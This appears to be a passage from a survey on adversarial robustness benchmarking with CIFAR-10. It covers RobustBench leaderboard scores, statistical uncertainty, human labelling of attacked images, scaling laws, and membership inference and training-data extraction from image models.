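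A fixed test encourages people to design defences that pass it. RobustBench therefore also accepts results from attacks that outsiders tailor to a particular defence, and lists the lowest accuracy that any attack has produced as the "best known" figure. AutoAttack gives a warning if Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. Such a drop suggests that the gradients were misleading. One paper reported 52.4% accuracy for its defence, but AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50% and gave the warning. Accuracy fell to 7.40% when the organisers ran Square Attack again from 30 random starting points.

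### The leading scores

The table gives the best known robust accuracy among all entries published by the end of each year, as RobustBench listed them in April 2026.

| Published by the end of | Best robust accuracy | Additional training data |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | none |
| 2019 | 59.53% | extra images |
| 2020 | 65.87% | extra images |
| 2021 | 66.56% | extra images |
| 2022 | 66.56% | extra images |
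| 2023 | 71.07% | 50 million synthetic images |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 300 million synthetic images |

The first row is the MIT group's CIFAR-10 model. Older copies of the leaderboard agree with these figures. The top score on RobustBench was 65.87% in about November 2020 and 71.07% in a copy from early 2024, which Carlini used as a test question for language models. The MIT group's score is 44.04% in all of them, so for years researchers could compare new models with the MIT model without repeating the old experiment.

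The top-ranked model in April 2026 came from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) and classified 93.68% of unattacked images correctly. According to *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, the best models are often very large and trained by industrial laboratories with big computing budgets.

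In April 2026, the leaderboard had no entries dating from 2025 or 2026. A better defence could exist without appearing there, because the ranking depends on researchers submitting their models and on volunteers maintaining it. RobustBench's code had apparently not changed since about March 2025.

A different model would have led the leaderboard if it had used AutoAttack alone, under which that model's accuracy was 75.28%. This model adds a component called MeanSparse to Bartoldson and colleagues' network. MeanSparse replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself, which removes small disturbances much as rounding the pixels of a digit does. It also removes the gradients an attacker would follow. An attack that substitutes an approximate gradient for this step reduced accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without MeanSparse.

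The same thing happened with two other entries that add a component to an existing model:

| Component and base model | Base model alone | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the leader of 2024 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on the leader of 2023 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block on the leader of 2021 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

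The attackers broke the Neural ODE entry partly by using altered images they had computed on the base model. In all three cases, the added component seemed to help, but under a stronger attack the model scored lower than the base model had. The base models might also lose a little under attacks designed for them, so the components may be useless rather than harmful. With AutoAttack alone, they would have appeared to add between 1 and 5 points. The correction was possible because the models' parameters were shared, since an outsider needs the actual model to attack it.

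### What 10,000 test images can resolve

Even if AutoAttack always found the worst possible change, a score would depend on which 10,000 photographs happen to be in the test set. If a model's true robust accuracy is p and the test set has n images, the standard error, which is the typical size of this chance variation, is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 0.71 and n = 10,000, the standard error is √(0.71 × 0.29/10,000) ≈ 0.0045, or 0.45 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from roughly 70.1% to 71.9%.

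In April 2026 the fourth and fifth models on the leaderboard scored 71.07% and 70.69%, a difference of 0.38 points, or 38 photographs. If each model had been tested on its own independent random sample of 10,000 photographs, the standard error of the difference would be √2 × 0.45, or about 0.64 points. Two equally robust models would then often differ by at least 0.38 points, so the gap would be weak evidence that the fourth model is more robust.

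But both models faced the same photographs, and most of the chance variation comes from how hard the photographs are. An unusually blurred frog is likely to defeat both, and then it has no effect on the gap between them. Yadav and Bottou's rule from the first section requires the lead, counted in images, to be at least 1.7 times the square root of the number of images on which the models disagree. With a lead of 38, the two models can disagree on up to 499 images:

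- If they disagree on 400, split 219 to 181, the rule requires a lead of 34, so the fourth model is probably better.
- If they disagree on 1,000, split 519 to 481, the rule requires a lead of 54, so the order could be chance.

The leaderboard shows only total scores, not how many images two models disagree on. Anyone who has both models can count these images. The comparison is slightly less clean than for ordinary accuracy, because AutoAttack alters each photograph differently for each model and makes some random choices. The random choices matter very little; repeating the evaluation with four random seeds changed the score of a strong CIFAR-10 model by about 0.02 points, or two images.

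A better attack can change a model's measured robustness far more than sampling error does. One lowered MeanSparse's robust accuracy of 75.28% by 2.18 points, about five times the standard error. More test images would have reduced the standard error but would not have corrected the original figure, because the attack used to measure it was too weak.

### Whether constant reuse has spoiled the test set

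Researchers have tested models on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 images for more than fifteen years and have tended to keep whatever scored best, so some of the progress could be luck. Suppose 100 models all have a true robust accuracy of 71% and make their mistakes independently. The best of them will score about 2.5 standard errors too high on average, or a little over 72%, which will look like a gain of one point. Real models resemble each other and fail on many of the same images, which makes the effect smaller, but researchers who repeatedly adjust a method after seeing its test score could make it larger.

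A new test set can show how serious this is. Benjamin Recht and three colleagues built one for CIFAR-10 in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018). They selected about 2,000 pictures that no classifier's developer had used from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection the original photographs came from, following the original selection procedure as closely as they could. They then ran a wide range of published classifiers on the new pictures, without any adversarial attack.

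Accuracy was between 4 and 10 percentage points lower on the new test set. The popular VGG and ResNet families of networks dropped from about 93% to about 85%. The newer and more accurate models lost less, and the order of the classifiers stayed much the same. Too much tuning to the old test set should have hurt the most recent models most, because their developers had had the longest time to learn from it. Recht and his colleagues concluded that the new pictures probably differed slightly from the old ones, despite their care in matching them.

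Yadav and Bottou's recovered MNIST digits allow a closer test, because those 50,000 images belonged to the original test set and nobody had to imitate a selection procedure. They rebuilt the set by following the published description and comparing their results with the 10,000 known digits until the two matched almost perfectly. Errors rose only slightly on the recovered digits, and the ranking of classifiers broadly held. Yadav and Bottou credit the stable ranking to comparing classifiers on the same images. A lucky choice of digits raises every score a little but rarely puts a worse classifier ahead of a better one.

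Both experiments suggest that reuse has done little damage to the rankings, but that the scores themselves are less reliable. Recht and his colleagues tried to copy CIFAR-10 exactly, using images from the same source, and the accuracy of good networks still fell by 8 points. A company whose photographs differ from CIFAR-10 in every respect has no reason to expect the published accuracy.

### From CIFAR-10 to other images

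Neither experiment involved attacks, so Croce and colleagues checked whether robust accuracy behaves the same way. They attacked the leaderboard's models, which were all trained on CIFAR-10, using images from three variants of the dataset. One was Recht and colleagues' new test set, now called CIFAR-10.1. Another, CINIC-10, has the same ten classes but includes pictures from ImageNet, shrunk to 32×32 pixels. The third, CIFAR-10-C, contains the original test images with blur, noise, fog and other damage added.

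Robustness on CIFAR-10 clearly correlated with robustness on the variants. But the models compared ranged from about 40% to more than 65%, and a correlation over such a wide range shows only that much better models stay better, so it can't confirm the order of adjacent entries in the table. A score of 71% on CIFAR-10.1, which has 2,000 images, has a standard error of about 1 point, larger than many of the gaps between such entries.

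The variants also keep CIFAR-10's image size and ten classes. RobustBench ranks models separately on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 classes, with a tenth as many training images per class. Developers train a new model for CIFAR-100, and the budget is again 8/255. The ranking therefore tests whether a method works on another dataset, not whether a model already trained on CIFAR-10 does. The table compares seven methods that appear in both rankings with the same type of network.

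| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Large WideResNet, 50 million synthetic images | 70.69% | 42.66% |
| MixedNUTS, a combination of two networks | 69.71% | 41.80% |
| Adaptive smoothing, also a combination | 68.06% | 38.72% |
| Large WideResNet, extra images | 65.87% | 36.88% |
| Large WideResNet, 1 million synthetic images | 64.20% | 34.64% |
| XCiT-L12, extra images | 57.58% | 35.08% |
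| Smaller WideResNet, no extra data | 56.17% | 28.86% |

A WideResNet is a wide version of the ResNet, a convolutional design. The WideResNets and the combinations built on them rank in the same order in both columns. XCiT-L12, a transformer, was 6.6 points behind the model above it on CIFAR-10 but level with it on CIFAR-100, possibly because learning from other images helps more when each class has few training examples. Grosse's view fits these rankings better than a simple yes or no does. Adding data and enlarging the network helped on both datasets, but the gap between the two designs depended on the dataset.

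MeanSparse repeated its CIFAR-10 result on CIFAR-100. Adding it to the leading CIFAR-100 model raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 42.67% to 44.78%, but a stronger attack reduced this to 42.25%. This suggests that the flaw is in the method rather than specific to one dataset.

It is much harder to tell whether the CIFAR-10 ranking also holds on ImageNet, which matters more for applications. In 2021 the ImageNet ranking for L∞ attacks had only 6 entries, compared with 63 for CIFAR-10. It uses the customary ImageNet budget of 4/255, half that for CIFAR-10. Each model may also preprocess the images in its own way and at its own resolution, so the set of possible changes the attacker searches differs between entries. Attacking all 50,000 of the usual test images would take too much computation, so the organisers use a fixed random sample of 5,000. Because of these differences, comparing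 the two tables can't show how well a CIFAR-10 ranking predicts an ImageNet one.

Larger images also leave more room for software errors. In May 2022, RobustBench corrected its separate ranking for damaged ImageNet images because its program had been resizing and cropping images that were already the right size. The correction swapped the top two models. CIFAR-10 images normally need no resizing, which removes one source of such errors.

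Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) challenge the leaderboard more directly in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* They argue that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because it changes pictures so much that a simple detector can catch it, and that results on small images may not hold for larger ones. Their detector, which needs only the picture and not the network, breaks each picture down into wave patterns of different frequencies and learns which combinations are typical of attacked images. On CIFAR-10 it caught all the AutoAttack images in the test, though its published score implies about 23 false alarms for every 300 attacks caught. It missed 43% of the images made by the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that will fool the network.

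On ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32×32 pixels, the detector missed 11% of the AutoAttack images, and on 64×64 versions it missed 4%. Lorenz and colleagues emphasise this drop, which suggests that such attacks become easier to detect as resolution increases. But the detector missed 0% of the attacks on CIFAR-10, whose images are also 32×32, so the content of the pictures matters as well as their size.

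These results don't show that the leaderboard ranks models wrongly. Lorenz and colleagues attacked undefended networks, and their attacker didn't know about the detector. Carlini and Wagner had already shown that such a detector may do little against an attacker who knows about it. But RobustBench measures only whether a classifier keeps the right label, and Lorenz and colleagues are right that an application could have other protection. Croce and colleagues warn that a good score on their benchmark doesn't guarantee safety in real use.

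### An attempt to repeat published results

RobustBench's organisers try to make their results easy to repeat. Moulton, McCully and Hastings (2024), in *Confronting the Reproducibility Crisis*, show what can happen when a project ages. They tried to repeat the results of a survey of certified robustness, which seeks mathematical proof that no change within a given limit can alter a model's answer. The survey team had published its code, a toolkit called VeriGauge that was only a few years old, and had tested it on standard datasets, including MNIST.

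The first problem was installation, which failed because some of the required software was no longer available in the listed versions and one package contained a command written in an outdated version of the programming language Python. VeriGauge also relied on a part of the TensorFlow library that TensorFlow's developers had removed in version 2. The older TensorFlow ran only on older versions of Python, which current operating systems no longer supplied. When Moulton and colleagues found a combination of software versions that worked, it couldn't use their new graphics card, so they found an old computer with the same model of card as in the original study.

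The main program then ran out of memory. They doubled its memory to 16 gigabytes and, when that failed, added 64 gigabytes of disk space as a substitute. The program got further, but then tried to use 18.5 gigabytes on a graphics card that had 8. They ended up running only 16 of the original tests, and these only "more or less" successfully.

Moulton and colleagues compared the published accuracy of one network design on unattacked MNIST digits with their own results. The survey's website lists five figures, apparently for versions of the network trained in different ways. Three of the new results were within a percentage point of the old ones. The other two were lower, at 78% instead of 83.27% and 28% instead of 35.87%. They treat these differences as evidence that the original study is hard to reproduce.

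A simpler explanation may be that the new test used only 100 digits, which would explain why all five new figures are whole percentages. With 100 digits, the standard error is 3.7 points for the first of these two results and 4.8 for the second, so both differences are less than two standard errors and could be due to chance. Running the same network on all 10,000 test digits would show whether the results really differ. The failure to run most of the tests at all is much stronger evidence of a problem.

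None of the obstacles that Moulton and colleagues list concerned the images. Anyone could still obtain the same MNIST digits, but a result also depends on the program, dozens of libraries written by other people, and hardware that manufacturers stop supporting. Moulton and colleagues recommend archives of old software, more detailed instructions, and containers, which package a program with the exact versions of all the software it needs. A container would have prevented most of the installation problems, though not the lack of memory.

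RobustBench results are easier to reproduce than VeriGauge results because users can download trained models and run one standard attack, but they still depend on software versions. When the organisers added ImageNet, they found that using different versions of the same libraries changed a model's accuracy on unaltered images by up to 0.16 percentage points, or 8 of the 5,000 images. They now specify which versions to install. The RobustBench package page also recommends the latest development version over the last stable release, because automatic model downloads may no longer work in the stable release.

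## Whether people can still label attacked CIFAR-10 images

RobustBench relies on the assumption that changes of up to 8/255 per pixel never alter what a picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues, whose network led the ranking, checked this by looking at the pictures. Networks classify almost all unattacked CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, but the best robust accuracy before their work was 71%, and they originally wanted to know whether larger networks and more training data would close the gap.

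### What larger networks and more data would achieve

They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, so they used up to 100 million synthetic pictures at a time, made in the same style by diffusion models. They varied the pictures' quality by changing how many steps a diffusion model took to remove noise. The pictures had an FID of 35.54 with 5 steps and 1.82 with 20. Their best generator reached 1.65.

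They then fitted a formula to the results:

L = A/N^α + B(1 + FID)^ζ/D^β + E(1 + FID)^ε

L is the network's error on test images, combining attacked and unattacked versions. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. Each term accounts for part of the error:

- A/N^α is the part that a larger network would remove.
- B(1 + FID)^ζ/D^β is the part that more training images would remove. The fitted ζ is negative, so adding images helps less when they are poor.
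- E(1 + FID)^ε is the part that remains however large the network and the dataset become. Better images reduce it to E, but not to zero.

The fitted values are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ζ = −0.28 and ε = 0.16. Because α and β are small, halving the first term takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images.

A separate straight-line fit converts the error L into robust accuracy, as 1.2575 − 0.7496·L. For a network with 366 million parameters and 500 million training images at an FID of 1.65, the three error terms are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561. Their sum is 0.695, which converts to about 73.7%. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of this size, and it scored 73.71% under AutoAttack. The close match is partly luck, because the line predicts accuracy under a slightly weaker attack and the training also included real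 photographs. A more useful test was the formula's implication that the previous WideResNet record holder was too large for its training data. The result supported this, as a network less than a third of the size, trained on more images with the same amount of computing, scored 71.59%, compared with the record holder's 70.69%.

With an unlimited network and unlimited perfect images, the only error left is E, which is 0.48. That converts to 89.8%, the predicted plateau near 90%. With images from the best generator in the study, the limit would be about 84%.

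The plateau is much less certain than the predictions for networks of ordinary size. No network in the study scored above 74%, so the conversion line extends about 16 points beyond the data. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a more complicated formula, in which E is 0.52, which the same line converts to 87%. A minimum error also doesn't have to mean a minimum number of mistakes. They trained with slightly softened labels, which discourage complete certainty, so even a network that was always right could have an error above zero.

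### The computing behind a small dataset

Adversarial training takes a lot of computing. With a ten-step attack on every image, each training step takes about as much computing as running the network 27 times, compared with 3 times for ordinary training. The best model needed about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations (single additions or multiplications). It was trained on 500 million synthetic pictures, 300 million of them distinct, along with one real photograph for every seven synthetic ones. By the researchers' estimation method, training Llama 7B, a language model from Meta, took only about 28 times as much computing as training this model.

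Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance on attacked images would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors then available. At the same speed, those processors would train the existing best model in about two minutes. The researchers conclude that scaling alone is impractical and that progress needs better training methods and network designs.

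The small size of CIFAR-10 therefore no longer means that experiments on it need little compute. Anyone can still check the best model's score, but few university groups could repeat its training.

### What people saw

AutoAttack made the best network misclassify 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, each labelled all of these attacked images. The people used a web page, where they chose one of the ten classes for each image and marked their confidence as low or higher. After each attacked image, they labelled the original. They worked in batches of 100 at home or in the office over several days, with no special training.

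On average, people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and GPT-4 labelled 44% correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would also be right about all 7,371 images that the network had classified correctly. This gives an average human score of 90.46%, very close to the predicted plateau.

The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four participants gave the original label, or if one gave it with higher confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, most participants made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had added features of a bird, a deer or a dog that the original clearly lacked. In the others, the labelled object had become hard to make out.

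| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person, estimated | 90.46% | 96.46% |
| Network's score as a share of the person's | 81% | 82% |

A robust accuracy of 74% is about 82% of a human ceiling of 90%. Part of the gap between 74% and a perfect score came from marking the network wrong when people gave the same label, for example when both called a picture a dog.

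This weakens one of the usual reasons for choosing toy data, which is that anyone can tell a frog from a ship in a 32×32 picture. That helps only if someone looks at the attacked images, and an automatic benchmark just compares the network's answers on thousands of them with labels assigned before the attack. The same problem can occur in training. Bartoldson and colleagues show a horse that looked partly like a dog after the ten-step training attack, and adversarial training would teach the network to call it a horse.

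### How much weight the human study can bear

Three people is a very small sample, and all three were team members who knew the images had been attacked. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge the small number and put some of the images in an online quiz so others could add their answers.

The figure of one image in ten is also probably too high. People's accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the originals, which implies that they mislabelled at least 11% of the originals, or about 300 pictures. They mislabelled about 950 after the attack, so roughly a third of those mistakes may reflect photographs that were already unclear. The attack itself probably spoiled 6 or 7 images in 100, which fits the 727 invalid images better than the 90% ceiling does.

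Nobody labelled the 7,371 attacked images on which the network kept the original label. People may also see a different class in some of these, in which case the network got credit for a wrong answer, as the robust digit classifiers did in the experiment by Jacobsen and colleagues. Correcting for any such images would lower both the human ceiling and the network's score.

Removing the invalid images can overstate the network's robustness for another reason. AutoAttack looks for any change within the budget that produces a wrong answer. When it turns a picture into something else, a different change within the budget may fool the network and leave the object recognisable. The 79.49% therefore doesn't measure robustness to valid attacks. Measuring that would require a new search that accepts only valid images.

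Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, also found that small changes to an image can alter what people see. Changes computed on robust networks strongly affected which category people saw, while those computed on ordinary networks did not. This may explain why the assumption behind RobustBench seemed safe at first. An attack on a weak network can succeed with a pattern that doesn't change what people see. As networks rely more on the features that people use, an attack has to alter those features, so a fixed budget that was harmless for early models produces more invalid images for later ones.

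Earlier work had found a weaker effect. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), most participants made more mistakes on attacked pictures, but they saw them only briefly, while Bartoldson's participants had unlimited time. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that within-budget attacks on a robust CIFAR-100 model "not infrequently" affected people in similar ways, but gives no count.

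People may notice a change to an image and still label it correctly. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people spotted attacked images more than 80% of the time at 8/255. This shows that changes within that budget are often visible, but not that they stop people from labelling the images. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) cite the 90% plateau without disputing it. They also laid strong geometric patterns over ImageNet pictures from ten distinct classes, and six people still labelled more than 93% correctly at every strength. Those patterns are far more obvious than a change of 8/255, but no algorithm had chosen them to make the pictures look like another class.

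### Why the rest of the gap remains

Even without the invalid images, the network scored 17 points below the average person. Prach and Lampert (2025), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, attribute such gaps mainly to a shortage of training data. They build an artificial task in which each example is a row of +1s and −1s followed by one tiny value. An arbitrary table assigns a label to every possible row, and the tiny value has the same sign as the label.

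An ordinary classifier can reach 100% accuracy by reading the tiny value. An attacker can erase that value with a tiny change, so a robust classifier has to learn the table instead. If the row has 20 values, the table has 2²⁰ entries, or about a million, and 50,000 training examples cover less than 5% of them. The classifier can do no better than chance on the rest, which limits its robust accuracy to about 52%, although a classifier with the whole table would reach 100%.

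Prach and Lampert found a similar but less extreme result in CIFAR-10. They used principal component analysis to remove the 512 patterns that vary most between pictures. Only about 2% of the variation was left, but an ordinary network still classified about 85% of the test pictures correctly. A small change can wipe out such faint patterns, so a robust network can't rely on them. When the researchers kept the faint patterns and the 16 strongest ones, an ordinary network reached 86% accuracy and a robust one 35%.

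On real CIFAR-10 images, each doubling of the training set raised robust accuracy by about 5 points, while adding computation without more data helped much less. More data also helped on MNIST and CIFAR-100. The networks could learn to label the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly, even with a guarantee against attack, but did far worse on the test images, so they were large enough for the data available.

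Prach and Lampert assume that people classify attacked images almost perfectly. Despite the apparent conflict, this may well be compatible with Bartoldson's study, because people could be reliable on the much smaller changes that Prach and Lampert allow but not on larger ones. Their limit is an L2 size of 36/255, or 0.14. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 produces a change with an L2 size of 1.74, about twelve times as large.

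Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look instead at which images a network accepts as members of a class. They start with random noise and adjust it until the network is more than 90% confident that it shows, say, a cat. After doing this many times, they estimate in how many independent directions the resulting images vary:

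d = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component. If ten components vary equally and the others don't vary at all, d is 10. Real photographs of one CIFAR-10 class have a d of about 10. The images that an ordinary network assigns to one class have a d of about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072. These images vary in nearly every dimension of the space of possible pictures, so any photograph of a dog is close to an image that the network would confidently classify as a cat.

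Among 18 networks, including Bartoldson's, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have a lower d, but even the most robust had a d of about 250. The same trend held on ImageNet, which has larger photographs. This is only a correlation, and adversarial training could be raising robustness and lowering d separately.

Some of Salvatore and colleagues' own pictures fit Bartoldson's finding better than their assumption that attacks that fool networks don't fool people. The images that ordinary networks accept look like noise, but a few of those that the most robust networks accept are recognisable as a horse, a dog or a deer. An attack that pushes a photograph towards what such a network classifies as a dog could easily add something that people also see as a dog.

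Other researchers have suggested that robustness and accuracy conflict. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, prove a limit on this conflict for problems with two classes. If the classifier can be as complex as necessary, defending against changes of size ε moves the boundary between the classes by at most an amount proportional to ε or √ε, depending on how smooth the ideal boundary is. The theorem limits how far the boundary moves, but it doesn't measure the share of images on the wrong side, so it doesn't show how many percentage points of accuracy a classifier loses on CIFAR-10 when defended against changes of up to 8/255.

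### Attacks that have to keep the label

Bartoldson and colleagues want attacks that produce only valid images. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, build this condition into the definition of an attack, and write that perfect robust accuracy under the usual budgets may be "neither achievable nor desirable". They replace the size of a change δ with a measure of how far it moves a picture x towards another class:

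threat(x, δ) = max over u of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0)/g(x, u)

Each u is a direction that leads to a different label, ⟨δ, u⟩ is how far the change δ moves the picture in that direction, and g is how far the picture can move in that direction before its label changes. If g is 10, a change that moves the picture 4 units along u has a threat of 0.4. A change of the same size at right angles to every such direction has a threat of 0. Blur or noise can therefore count as safe even when it alters some pixels by almost the full range.

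In practice, they estimate the directions from training images of other classes and test the measure on ImageNet. Images on a straight line between a photograph of a cat and one of a dog look like the two photographs overlaid, not like an animal that is half cat and half dog. The measure might therefore miss the kind of subtle redrawing that misled people on CIFAR-10, and only human labels could show whether it does.

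*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) requires a classifier to withstand most changes within the usual budget instead of all of them. On CIFAR-10, its method beat the alternatives by six points when the classifier had to withstand 99% of the changes. This target is sensible for random disturbances, but a deliberate attacker needs only one change from the remaining 1%.

Some researchers drop the limit on pixel changes and try to preserve the picture's subject instead. Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Adversarial Attack*, generate new pictures of the same object or category with a different pose, viewpoint or background. Strong attacks of this kind can distort the main object, so Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, add a less prominent object to absorb much of the change. They report that people still see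 the original subject as the main content while the classifier returns the wrong label. Without a pixel limit, whether such an attack is valid depends entirely on what people see.

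## Attacks that reveal training data, and the need to retrain models many times

Some attackers want to find out which images a model was trained on, rather than make it fail. If the images were hospital scans, merely showing that a particular patient's scan was among them is a breach of privacy. Copyright owners are interested too, because proof that a company trained an image generator on their pictures could help them in court.

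A membership inference attack determines whether a given image was in the training set, and an extraction attack recovers training images from the model. The success of both is hard to measure because a model can do well on an image, or generate something very similar, without having trained on it. Researchers therefore compare models trained with the image to models trained without it. They can train hundreds of models on CIFAR-10 to do this, but not hundreds of large image generators.

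### Comparing each image with itself

A model usually makes smaller errors on its training images than on new ones, so the simplest test labels an image as training data if its error is below some threshold. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tried this on a CIFAR-10 classifier. The test was right 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. But among the 1% of images with the lowest error, which it should have identified most reliably, it was right only 48% of the time. Many of those images had low error because they were easy to classify.

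Their own method measures the effect of including each image by training many models on random halves of the dataset. A dataset of four images, A, B, C and D, has six possible halves: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. If one model is trained on each half, every image is included in training for three models and left out for the other three, so six models provide a comparison for every image.

Carlini and colleagues trained 256 models on CIFAR-10, with each image in the training sets of 128 models and absent from the other 128. If they had left out only one image per model, they would have needed 50,000 models for each of the 50,000 images to be absent once.

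For each model they compute the score φ = log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model gives to the image's correct label. They fit one bell curve to the scores from models trained with the image and another to the scores from models trained without it. Then they calculate how much better the first curve explains the score φ* of the model under attack:

Λ = N(φ*; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(φ*; μ_out, σ_out²)

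Here μ and σ are the average and spread of each set of scores. The invented figures below, in which every spread is 1, show why this works better than a threshold.

| | Typical frog | Unusual frog |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with the image in training | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Average score without it | 5.8 | −1.0 |
| Score of the model under attack | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| Λ | 1.02 | about 1,300 |

The model under attack gives the correct label a probability of 99.8% for the typical frog and 94% for the unusual one. An attack that only applied a threshold to these probabilities would pick the typical frog as the more likely training image. But models that never trained on that frog score almost as high on it, so its score is little evidence that it was in the training set. Models trained without the unusual frog typically give its correct label a probability of only 27%, so the 94% is much stronger evidence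 that the model trained on it.

On CIFAR-10, this method identified 8.4% of the training images at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. With 25,000 images in training and 25,000 left out, that is about 2,100 correct identifications and 25 false ones. The threshold test identified practically none at that rate. Average accuracy rose only from 59.4% to 63.8%, which hides most of the improvement. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how many members a test finds at a very low false-alarm rate. A test that gives certain answers for 0.1% of people and random ones for the rest has almost the same average accuracy as pure guessing, but it fully exposes those few people.

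Each CIFAR-10 model took six minutes to train, so 256 of them took about 26 hours. The attack worked much less well with fewer than 64 models. On ImageNet, the researchers trained only 64 and ran the attack once instead of ten times. They also found that ImageNet classifiers were harder to attack at low false-alarm rates than CIFAR-10 classifiers, even though the CIFAR-10 classifiers had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. Leakage on CIFAR-10 is therefore a poor guide to leakage on larger photographs.

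CIFAR-10 contains pictures of things like frogs and trucks, so nobody's privacy depends on it. Carlini and colleagues accept this, but argue that a dataset is valuable for what it shows about machine learning. For the same reason, they moved two datasets more obviously relevant to privacy into an appendix, because they considered them too simple to support general conclusions. Grosse defended toy problems in a similar way. Retraining did help Carlini and colleagues find an explanation here. When they added 1,000 wrongly labelled pictures to the training set, these were far easier to identify as members than ordinary pictures, which suggests that unusual examples are the most exposed.

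### Generative models trained on a tenth of the data

Hilprecht, Härterich and Bernau (2019), in *Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks Against Generative Models*, had earlier used a simpler design. They trained VAEs and GANs on random 10% subsets of the training images, with ten subsets for MNIST and five for Fashion-MNIST, and kept the other 90% as non-members. They also trained both kinds of model on a tenth of CIFAR-10. They chose small subsets to provoke overfitting.

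The training images were chosen at random, so the researchers could measure how often a test was right across many images. This design doesn't show how a model's output for a given image would differ with and without training on it.

The harder task was to pick out 100 training images that had been mixed with 100 others. The easier task was to identify which of two groups of 100 images came from the training set, as a regulator might when investigating the misuse of a whole dataset. The table shows accuracy on the easier task, where guessing gives 50%.

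| Model and evidence used | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, generated images | 75% | 70% | 65% |
| VAE, generated images | almost 100% | 90% | 73% |
| VAE, accuracy of rebuilt images | 100% | 99% | 100% |

The tests on generated images look for ones unusually close to the image being tested. By this measure, VAEs leaked more than GANs on all three datasets. For single images, these tests were right at most 60% of the time. The test on rebuilt images was right 70% of the time on MNIST, 57% on Fashion-MNIST and 99% on CIFAR-10.

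An older test, which uses the GAN's discriminator, did no better than guessing on MNIST but was right almost every time on CIFAR-10. The new test, which uses generated images, was more accurate than the older one on digits and clothes but much less accurate on CIFAR-10's photographs. Hilprecht and colleagues attribute the poor result to their CIFAR-10 models, which generated images so blurry that no object was recognisable. Images that poor are unlikely to be close to any training image, whatever the model has memorised.

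The choice of distance measure also depended on the dataset. One measure compared the colours in two images, so it could not be used on greyscale digits. It did no better than guessing on CIFAR-10, which has colour images.

These accuracies are for models trained on very little data. When the researchers trained a VAE on 40% of the MNIST training digits instead of 10%, the accuracy of the test on generated images fell from almost 100% to 58% on the easier task, while the test on rebuilt images still reached 98.5%. The small training sets made leakage easy to study but also made some of it look much worse than it would with more data.

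### Recovering training images from CIFAR-10 models

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) trained 16 diffusion models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's training images. Diffusion models had by then largely replaced GANs. They generated 65,536 pictures from each model, compared all 1,048,576 with the whole training set, and found copies of 1,280 different training images, or about 2.5% of the set.

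Deciding what counts as a copy was difficult. With a strict limit on pixel distance, nearly all the matches were plain blue skies or green landscapes, which resemble many training images at once. Other measures of similarity failed too. The researchers settled on a relative distance:

distance to the nearest training image / (0.5 × average distance to the 50 nearest)

One generated image of sky was 0.06 from its nearest training image, but many other training images of sky were about as close, so the ratio is near 2. Another generated image was 0.07 from its nearest training image, while almost all the other training images were more than 0.2 away. If the 50 nearest averaged 0.2, the ratio would be 0.7. The second image is much more likely to be a copy, although its pixel distance is larger. This check requires a complete, searchable training set, which CIFAR-10 provides. The researchers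 also printed all the recovered images beside the originals so readers can judge the matches.

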